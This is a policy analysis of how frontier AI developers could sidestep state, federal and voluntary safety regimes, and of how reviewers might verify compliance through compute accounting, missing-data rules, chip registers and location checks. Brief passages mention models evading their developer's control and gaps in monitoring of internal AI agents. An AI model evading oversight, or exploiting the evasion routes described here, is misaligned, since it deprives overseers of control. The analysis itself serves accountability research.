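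"Voluntary" may also be the wrong word for these pledges. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The Center is an advocacy group and a fierce critic of the administration, but the events support its reading fairly well.

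### What is known about movement so far

No one has publicly shown that a developer took any of the five routes described below to escape a check. The texts show only that the routes are open, which is a much weaker finding than those from Ghana's polling stations.

California's law has applied for less than a year, and New York's has not yet taken effect. California's first annual report on serious incidents, due from January 2027, will combine and anonymise the incidents and need not cover breaches of company frameworks. Nobody can measure displacement without data on conduct outside the rules, and companies currently hold nearly all of it.

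### Models that stay inside the company

In California, a developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making it available to a third party. A developer that uses a model only to write its own code or run its own research has not deployed it, so it does not have to publish a report.

The law requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies. In New York, the new office has to agree to any other schedule. Both states exempt reports about internal use from their public records laws. A developer that keeps a model in-house therefore sends the state a confidential summary, possibly months after the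 work began, instead of publishing a report at the time of release.

The federal framework has a larger gap. Its 30-day period counts back from the date a developer plans to give the model to other partners, and a model that never leaves the company has no such date. The developer could still volunteer such a model for testing.

Companies have several innocent reasons to hold a model back. Testing takes time, running a large model for the public is expensive, and a company may want its best model for its own research. The government asked for the limited release of GPT-5.6, and that release probably counted as deployment in California anyway, since the partners were third parties. To identify deliberate avoidance, a reviewer would need to know when serious internal use began, when the company first assessed the risk, and whether the time between the two grew after the law took effect. Outside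 testers have found gaps in how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

### Later training and heavier use

Developers improve a model after its main training run, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. They can also give a finished model more computing time for each question.

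California and New York both anticipated the first of these. Their laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations and count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. If a developer stops the main run at 0.9 × 10^26 operations and adds 0.2 × 10^26 afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model.

Three gaps remain:

- Computing at run time doesn't count, however much of it the model uses.
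- The line applies to each model separately, so two models at 0.6 × 10^26 each both stay under it. Nor do the laws mention a small model trained on the outputs of a large one.
- Later training calls for a new public report only if the model is "substantially modified", and each developer's framework describes how the developer decides that.

The last of these is probably the most useful to a developer that wants to avoid attention, because the developer only has to define "minor update" broadly and doesn't have to change its engineering.

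Developers have shifted effort towards later training and run-time computing, and this seems to be a technical change that happens to weaken a rule. It made models much better at mathematics and programming, which is reason enough for a company to make it. OpenAI released o1, an early model built to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, a year before California's governor signed SB 53. That timing doesn't rule out an attempt to avoid regulation, because a 2023 federal order had already set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The federal framework avoids the problem because the NSA is to judge what a model can do, not how the developer built it.

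### Hazards that the texts leave out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that evades the control of its developer or user, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

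If a criminal closely directs a model through a billion-dollar cyberattack, the model has human oversight. Read literally, the definition therefore seems to exclude the attack unless the model also escapes control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would together exceed the law's damage threshold, but no single incident would reach it. The state laws also exempt lawful federal government activity, so they are of little use for reviewing how the US armed forces use AI.

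Other regimes cover some of these gaps. The federal framework concerns only hacking ability, whether or not a human is in charge. Separate voluntary agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also cover biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The EU code names four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Neither the state laws nor the federal order names manipulation.

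No developer wants its model to manipulate people, but testers could shift their effort towards the hazards that appear in public reports, as Holmström and Milgrom's result would suggest. Nobody has shown this kind of displacement at an AI company. Even if testing did cluster on the named hazards, the reason could simply be that researchers have better tests for some dangers than for others. Comparing staff and tests per hazard before and after the laws would help to distinguish the two explanations.

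### Contractors and affiliates

SB 53 closes the easiest version of this route by counting affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so a company can't stay under it by splitting itself into small subsidiaries. The law also treats anyone who has "initiated" the training of a model as a developer, which probably covers a company that hires a contractor to do the work.

An independent firm that starts a training run on its own account needs no framework if its revenue is below the threshold. It only has to publish a basic report on such things as the model's release date and intended uses. A large company could later buy or license the model, and it is unclear from the law's text whether the model would then be treated as the buyer's own.

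The definition of deployment also has an exception for giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore pass an unreleased model to a contractor for months of further work without publishing anything. The exception is useful because it lets outside testers examine a model before release without triggering the duty to publish. But "developing" is a broad word, and it would be hard to say whether the exception covers a contractor that uses the model heavily while improving it.

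Renting data centres and hiring outside testers are ordinary business for AI developers, and neither suggests evasion. Nobody has shown that a developer outsourced work to hide it. New York's ownership statement, in which a privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, will make affiliates a little harder to hide, but it doesn't require the developer to name its contractors.

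### Borders

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This hardly limits its coverage of products sold over the internet, but it matters much more for internal use. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only in its California offices, the law would not entitle New York's office to be told about it.

The EU's rules mainly apply to models placed on the EU market, so companies can largely avoid them by not releasing models there. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. This is the clearest case of a developer changing its conduct by country in response to rules, but it was not displacement in the sense used here. Meta announced the decision openly and broke no promise, and the people who lost out were Europeans who wanted the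 model.

The Seoul commitments apply to companies rather than places, so a signatory that moves a training run abroad is still bound by them. The signatories include G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. But a company that never signed has promised nothing, and its home government may not care.

Secrecy about the US framework adds a problem for reviewers in other countries. Conner notes that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, testing bodies abroad could lose access to American models even if no developer tried to avoid their tests.

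### Rewriting the pledge

A developer can also change its pledge instead of its conduct. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

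In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accordingly has new sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, along with an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

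Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't keep one.

Anthropic's argument is about what criminologists would call replacement: if one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the dangerous model arrives anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer. That may well be true, but a promise to pause only matters when the company has a strong reason not to pause, and competition was the most foreseeable reason when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The critics have the stronger argument about the pledge's value, even if Anthropic is right about what a pause would achieve.

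Anthropic announced the revision and gave reasons for it, so it was not displacement. The revision also does not imply that the company has trained a model the old policy would have stopped. But for a reviewer, its effect resembles the lawful substitution that followed the 1963 test ban. An auditor who compares Anthropic's conduct with its current policy can't report a failure to pause as a breach, because the policy no longer requires a pause.

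SB 53 does little to stop a developer from weakening its own framework. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A company that expects to break its framework can therefore avoid the fine by weakening the framework first. It is arguable whether doing so is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic signed both a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't contain and a clause that lets companies revise their approach.

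Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026. Its page of policy versions lists a marked-up comparison for each of these revisions but none for version 3.0, which made the largest change. Reviewers would do well to keep their own copies of each version and to report the promises a company removes as well as those it breaks.

### Scores for frameworks and for compliance

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

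These grades assess what the documents contain, not whether companies follow them. The assessment found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Vague wording helps developers under California's SB 53, which fines companies for breaking their own frameworks but largely lets them choose the wording. The grades also predate Anthropic's revision and the start of the law, so a new round might look quite different.

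Actual compliance is harder to score. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model. The scores are based on public disclosures, so a zero may mean that a company neglected its security or only that it disclosed nothing about it.

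## Checking inputs as well as outcomes

Scores like these depend on what companies choose to disclose. Reviewers could learn more by watching the inputs to AI development as well as its outcomes.

### Why watch what an activity needs

A party under review can stage an outcome, delay it or redefine it. American air was slightly cleaner on days when the pollution monitors ran. The harm from a badly tested model may not appear until long after the auditors have finished. A developer can avoid reporting on a major upgrade as a new model by calling it a "minor update".

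Inputs are harder to disguise than outcomes, and one input may serve many forbidden activities. Suppose a developer wants to train a large model without the tests it has pledged to run. It would still need chips if it changed the place, time or method of training, or moved the work to another organisation or country. A complete record of chips and their use would expose all of these moves, though it would have to cover chips abroad to catch training there. Reviewers would be more likely to detect the training whichever route the developer chose, so it would gain little by switching routes.

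Checking inputs works best when a pledge forbids something. Many AI pledges instead require something, such as a safety test, and a developer that skips a test uses fewer chips and less staff time. The reviewer then has to look for a shortfall, which is easier to hide than an excess because a company can record ordinary engineering hours as safety work.

An input is worth watching if the activity requires it and it is scarce, hard to replace, and possible for reviewers to count. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium meet these conditions for nuclear weapons. A party needs paper for false voter registrations, but paper is so cheap and common that reviewers would learn nothing from counting sheets.

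### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's stock much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The IAEA calls the difference between what the books say should be there and what is there "material unaccounted for":

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that handles plutonium starts the year with 100 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 101 kg at the end. That leaves 9 kg unaccounted for (100 + 800 − 790 − 101). The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

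The missing 9 kg may still be just measurement error. If the plant kept its plutonium in sealed, numbered containers, any difference would call for an investigation. But a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles liquids and powders. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when such a plant balances its plutonium accounts. For receipts of 800 kg, that is a standard deviation of 8 kg, so a difference of 9 kg is unremarkable.

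If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors accept a false alarm 5% of the time, they should raise the alarm at about 13 kg (1.645 × 8). A theft of 8 kg then has only a 26% chance of setting it off. To raise that chance to 95%, the plant would have to cut its error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.3% of receipts.

Weighing everything again reduces only part of the error. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for nuclear accounting software, separates random error, which shrinks with repeated measurements, from systematic error, which generally doesn't. A badly calibrated scale causes systematic error. If the scale at the exit reads 0.5% high, the plant's 790 kg of shipments look about 4 kg heavier than they are, so a thief who knows this can take 4 kg a year and the books will still balance.

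More frequent balances don't help against slow theft either. Shoman cites a proof by Avenhaus and Jaech that, for a loss spread over a period, one balance for the whole period is at least as likely to detect it as a series of shorter ones with the same overall rate of false alarms. Dividing the plant into smaller areas also doesn't help. Smaller balances show where and when material went missing, and the proof doesn't apply to a sudden theft. But for slow losses, reviewers should add up the whole account before they test it.

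All of this concerns correctness. The formula compares a plant's books with its contents, so plutonium that never entered the books doesn't affect the result. Accounting at declared plants did not uncover Iraq's covert programme.

### Structure, process and outcome

Human rights reviewers faced a similar problem in reverse, because they had traditionally monitored civil and political rights by outcomes, such as disappearances and arbitrary detention. The United Nations' *Human Rights Indicators* argues that looking only at outcomes neglects the duty of conduct, meaning what a state agreed to do when it ratified a treaty. The UN human rights office had already drawn up a scheme of structural, process and outcome indicators for the committees that monitor treaties (OHCHR, 2006).

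| Indicator | For a ban on torture | For an AI safety pledge | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | the state has ratified the treaty and has a body that hears complaints | the developer has a safety framework and a board committee | a party that has not even set up the means to comply | rules that nobody follows |
| Process | how many complaints officials receive and what they do about them | the share of models tested before internal use; staff hours spent on tests | neglect, before any harm appears | work done badly or for show |
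| Outcome | how many prisoners suffer torture | serious incidents; dangerous abilities found in tests | harm, whatever its cause | hidden harm, delayed harm and luck |

Most published grades of AI companies assess structural indicators, such as the companies' frameworks, because these are public. Staff time and test budgets are process indicators, the category outsiders can currently see least. Outcome indicators are especially weak for AI catastrophes, since a careless developer could go years without causing one. The United Nations guide concludes that no single category of indicator can give a complete assessment.

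Mismatches between the number of models released, the hours spent testing and the failures recorded are often useful to a reviewer. If a developer doubles the number of models it releases but reports the same testing hours and still no failures, the reviewer has a reason to ask how it tested them, even though each figure alone would look fine.

### How AI inputs measure up

Compute (processing power and the chips that supply it) comes closest to meeting the four conditions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that the most advanced models need huge amounts of compute, and that chips are physical, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

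| Input | Necessary? | Scarce? | Hard to replace? | Countable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | yes, for large models | yes | partly; better algorithms reduce the need | chips yes, what they are doing much less so |
| Electricity | yes | in some places | yes, but more efficient chips need less | yes, though a meter can't show the purpose |
| Spending | yes | not for the largest companies | partly; partners can supply chips or staff instead | yes in total, but dividing it between projects takes judgement |
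| Staff time on safety | for careful testing | yes | partly, by contractors or automated tests | only from records that the company keeps |
| Test budget | usually | no | partly; staff can do unbilled work | yes, once someone defines a test |

The inputs in the last two rows are the closest to safety and the hardest to audit. If a regulator required developers to spend 5% of their staff time on safety, many engineers' existing work would probably be relabeled as safety work. A sudden fall in one of these inputs is more informative than its level. If a developer halves its testing hours just before a release, reviewers should ask why, however the developer defines testing, as long as that definition hasn't changed.

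Input monitoring also has drawbacks, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges several of them. Developers can get around a scheme that depends on the location or shipment of chips by renting computing capacity in another country. Even basic figures on location and capacity may reveal strategic secrets, so rival states may refuse to share them.

A count of chips should balance exactly, like a count of sealed containers, but an account of what the chips did will probably leave a remainder, like the account for a nuclear reprocessing plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and lets a verifier check it. The data centre must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

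Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Over 90 days they supply 216 million chip-hours. If each chip manages about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, takes about 71 million chip-hours. That is about a third of the total, so reviewers can rule out such a run by verifying just over two-thirds of the hours. To rule out a run of 10^25, the EU's threshold, they would have to verify about 97%.

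Verifying an hour is much harder than logging it. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They think most verification methods they cover need years of research, though physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology.

### How a compute threshold loses force

Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. A threshold relies on a given amount of computing corresponding roughly to a given level of danger, and better algorithms weaken that link. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

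If the halving continued at that rate after October 2023, when the federal order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, then by December 2026 a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 2023 methods and 10^26 operations using about 4 × 10^24, roughly a twenty-fifth as many. The reduction would be sixfold at the slow end of the range and about 170-fold at the fast end. These figures are extrapolations, because the estimate rests on models released up to 2023, but even a sixfold reduction would put such a model well below the threshold.

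The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a real example in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Its base model, V3, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In the example of 100,000 chips, reviewers would have to verify about 99% of the chip-hours to rule out a run of that size.

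The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months for a decade, so the leading developers are still likely to stay above a fixed threshold. But the threshold stops covering the followers, who can build what the leaders had a few years earlier. That may be acceptable if the worry is the first appearance of a new danger, but the threshold becomes less effective every year as a check on how many people can build a model that helps with weapons.

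Training after the main run adds to the problem. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the training that turned V3 into R1, and made it good at reasoning, cost about $294,000, or about a twentieth of the nearly $6 million spent on V3 itself. California's law counts such training, but adding 5% to a total rarely pushes a model over a threshold, and the addition might go unnoticed in records with a 5% error.

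A training threshold does not count the computing used to run a model after training. Compute accounting for a whole data centre would include it, but serving ordinary customers uses the same chips in much the same way. Scher and Thiergart focus on the main training run but accept that agreements may eventually have to cover run-time use and any training after that run.

Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover many smaller developers, and reviewers would have to verify nearly every chip-hour to enforce it. Judging a model by its abilities, as the NSA is to do under the federal framework, avoids these problems but brings back the weaknesses of checking outcomes. A compute threshold is probably still worth having as an easy way to decide whom to examine first, as long as nobody treats a model below it as safe.

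### Permitted work done carelessly

Two developers could each train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations on the same number of chips. One tests whether its model helps with biological weapons and fixes the problems it finds, while the other releases its model untested. Their training accounts would be identical, because both did something the rules allow. Similarly, nuclear accounting can show that a reactor's fuel has not gone into weapons, but not that the operators run the reactor safely.

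Reviewing the inputs to safety work as well as its outcomes narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Records might show that a company spent 2,000 staff hours and $3 million on a test, but not whether the test was any good or whether managers read the result before they approved the release.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require developers to follow an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe. They use compute thresholds as a stand-in because AI safety is still too poorly understood to require safety cases. Reviewers who want to know whether a model is safe still have to examine the model and how the developer handled it.

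### Monitors that go silent

Both inputs and outcomes depend on records, and records have gaps. How a review regime treats the gaps affects how many it gets.

The EPA typically lets an outdoor air monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter and ignores the missing days. Zou told Resources, a podcast, that this amounts to treating them as average days. Suppose the soot level is 12 micrograms per cubic metre on 80 days of a quarter and 45 on the other ten. The true average is 15.7, but an agency that misses the ten bad days would report 12 while still taking 89% of its readings.

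In September 2013, officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A soot monitor on a nearby fire station recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014 rather than trying to settle what happened that week. The monitor normally delivered 88% of its readings, but that share was 28 percentage points lower on alert days.

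Alerts are a good test because local governments issue them from their own forecasts, so officials know in advance that the air will probably be bad. Mu and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day, and flagged 11.7%, or about 159, for unusual patterns around alerts. Chance alone would produce about 68, so the list certainly includes monitors where nothing improper happened. But the flagged monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, where 23 of the 86 tested were flagged. They were also more common in counties that had broken federal limits, where officials had the most to gain.

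EPA staff suggested to the researchers that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that this would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were meant to record. Whether or not the gaps were deliberate, they make the air look cleaner than it was. Estimates from nearby monitors suggest that pollution at the flagged soot monitors exceeded 15 micrograms, the level of the annual limit at the time, on about 23% of the missing days. Other monitors showed no such difference between missing and recorded days.

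In Mu and colleagues' model, an agency reports its clean days first and reveals violations only when the penalty for gaps forces it to. It reports everything only if the penalty for the first gap is at least the cost of a reading plus the fine for one more reported violation. If a reading costs $1,000 and the fine is $50,000, that penalty must be at least $51,000. Under the outdoor air rules, most gaps carry no penalty.

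### Filling gaps with high values

The US Acid Rain Program makes gaps expensive. It requires power plants to hold an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, and monitors in their chimneys measure emissions continuously. When a monitor fails, the plant must fill in the missing hours with a substitute value. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the online text of the federal rule, makes the substitute harsher as the monitor's record gets worse:

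- With data for at least 95% of hours, the plant fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours just before and after it. For a longer gap it must use the 90th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours, if that is higher.
- From 90% to 95%, the lenient treatment ends after eight hours, and the 95th percentile replaces the 90th.
- From 80% to 90%, the plant must use the highest value from the previous 720 valid hours.
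- Below 80%, it must use the maximum potential concentration, a ceiling set for the plant in advance.

The ceiling also applies when a plant has no earlier valid data, according to the eCFR. A plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide can use a lower substitute value if its operator shows that the equipment was working during the gap. An honest operator with a broken monitor therefore loses little, but one who switches off a monitor to hide a week of high emissions may have to report even higher ones.

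Zou told Resources that plants in the program report well over 90% of their data, and attributed this to the rule. The rule is a plausible cause, but chimney monitors are automatic and may be more reliable than outdoor ones anyway, and nobody ran the same program without the rule for comparison.

### A rule for missing AI records

Compute accounting already follows the right principle, since it counts unverified chip-hours against the data centre. A full equivalent of the Acid Rain rule would also put a number on each gap. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips declares a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations but has lost three days of logs. The gap covers 7.2 million chip-hours. If reviewers assume that all of those hours went to the declared run, they add about 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and puts the model over California's threshold.

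The unfavourable value depends on the promise. Reviewers should fill gaps with high values if the promise sets a limit, such as a cap on training, and with low values if it sets a duty. For a duty, a missing timesheet would count as no hours worked and a missing safety test as a failed one. Incident reports are more difficult because the number of incidents has no natural maximum, so reviewers could instead treat a missing quarterly report as a violation in itself.

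Three features of the Acid Rain rule seem worth copying. It treats short gaps in a good record leniently, so developers under a similar rule wouldn't have to fear every crashed server. The harsher values are known in advance, which leaves less to argue about afterwards. And a developer could get relief from those values by presenting other evidence, such as power readings showing that the chips were idle.

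The rule would still need a consequence. A power plant that reports higher emissions has to use up more allowances, but a developer that made a voluntary pledge might only receive a worse grade. Reviewers also need to know how many records should exist. They know a plant's operating hours, so they can spot a missing hour, but they cannot fill gaps in the logs of a data centre they don't know exists.

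## Tracking chips and electricity

An undeclared data centre still needs chips, which another company made and sold, and a lot of electricity. Reviewers can therefore search for it by tracking chips from the factory, or by looking for buildings that use power the way a data centre does.

### A chip register from factory to scrapyard

A chip register lists every advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. Seller and buyer both report each sale, so a chip that leaves the seller but never reaches the buyer shows up as a mismatch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a scheme that follows each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. A working register would also have to cover resale and scrapping, since a chip can be useful for years after its first owner has finished with it.

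| Stage | What the register records | What a reviewer can compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | working and faulty chips | the silicon wafers the factory used |
| Packaging | a serial number for each finished chip | deliveries of memory to the packager |
| Sale | the buyer and the buyer's ultimate owner | payment and customs records |
| Installation | the building and the server | a count on site |
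| Resale or lease | the new owner or user, and any new location | the other party's entry |
| Scrapping | the serial number and date of destruction | a witness's statement |

At the packaging stage, a reviewer can check one company's records against another's. A finished AI chip combines a processor from one company with stacks of high-bandwidth memory from another. Suppose each chip needs six stacks, the memory makers report delivering 6 million, and the packager reports 900,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 5.4 million stacks. The packager has to show that the other 600,000 stacks are in storage or were spoiled, because they would be enough for 100,000 unreported chips.

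This is practical only because so few companies make the parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates both the manufacture and packaging of advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for the most advanced chips isn't feasible at present, and even a simpler one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. But a register that relied on these companies would miss chips that China makes for itself, unless China took part. It also becomes harder to track chips after their first sale, when they start to spread among many owners.

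If a register began today, millions of chips would already be in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. Further work could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for.

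Knowing who owns a chip is also much easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 3 million chips, which is only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would locate more chips.

### Export controls and smuggling cases

For now, American export licences are the closest substitute for a register. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed.

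The rule also covers rented computing, which a scheme that tracks only shipments would miss. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

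The requirement applies to later transfers and changes of use as well as to the first export. A data centre that starts serving such customers two years after buying its chips would need a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. In effect, operators now have to keep part of a register themselves, recording who uses their chips and who owns those customers.

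Recent prosecutions suggest why the list of countries grew. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which exporters labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore, neither of which required a licence at the time. This looks like displacement from one country to another. The new rule may move the trade again. The Commerce Department can add more countries, but it would be reacting to the smugglers. A register would depend less on guessing the next country because it would track each chip.

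A case involving employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, raises the largest questions about inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors have charged Shuwei Shao with conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang to divert Nvidia-based servers to China. Some of the servers were allegedly for a company called Megaspeed and its customers. Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say Chang is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

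In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme also used replicas to pass US government inspections. If the allegations are true, the team counted the boxes correctly, but the count was no evidence of how many chips were at the site. An inspector would learn more by having a random sample of servers run a short calculation and identify their chips electronically.

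A chip's ownership can be as hard to track as its location. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. To capture these transfers in full, a register would have to include owners inside the United States and record leases as well as sales.

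These cases can't show how many chips smugglers move in total, because they include only trade that investigators found. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of a batch of 130 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports an arrest over servers worth more than $300 million.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to provide some way to tell whether advanced chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. In November, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill.

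The strictest option is to track chips by signal. For example, a server at a known place can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. The chip also needs a secret key to sign its reply, or another machine could answer for it.

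This would often be enough to tell Malaysia from northern China, but not one building from the next. It also can't show what the chip is doing. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or somewhere it shouldn't be, so the rules would have to specify who must explain the missing response, as with missing records.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. His account is plausible, but he co-sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

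The weaker options may matter more, because the Commerce Department could choose one of them instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let "periodic on-site audits or inventories" meet the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so the owner could prepare for them. This criticism is fair, and the alleged dummy servers strengthen it. The committee's version also gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

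### Why hidden sites are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of controlling chips into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focused mostly on chips already under monitoring.

Koopmanschap and Barten think current methods could in principle handle both monitored and new chips. At a monitored site, inspectors can use cameras, measure power and rerun a sample of jobs, and a scheme by Baker and colleagues layers several such checks. If doubts remain, inspectors can cut the power. For new chips, governments could as a last resort halt production at the few factories that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, and it is hard to imagine governments agreeing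 to stop the world's chip production over a suspected violation. Still, both fallbacks work whether the suspect site is large or small.

That fallback doesn't work for hidden sites, because nobody can switch off a site they haven't found. Smaller sites are also harder to find. The last column below uses the same chip speed as the earlier example of 100,000 chips.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Time to train with 10^25 operations |
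| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | ordinary air-conditioning units on something the size of a shipping container | 8 years |

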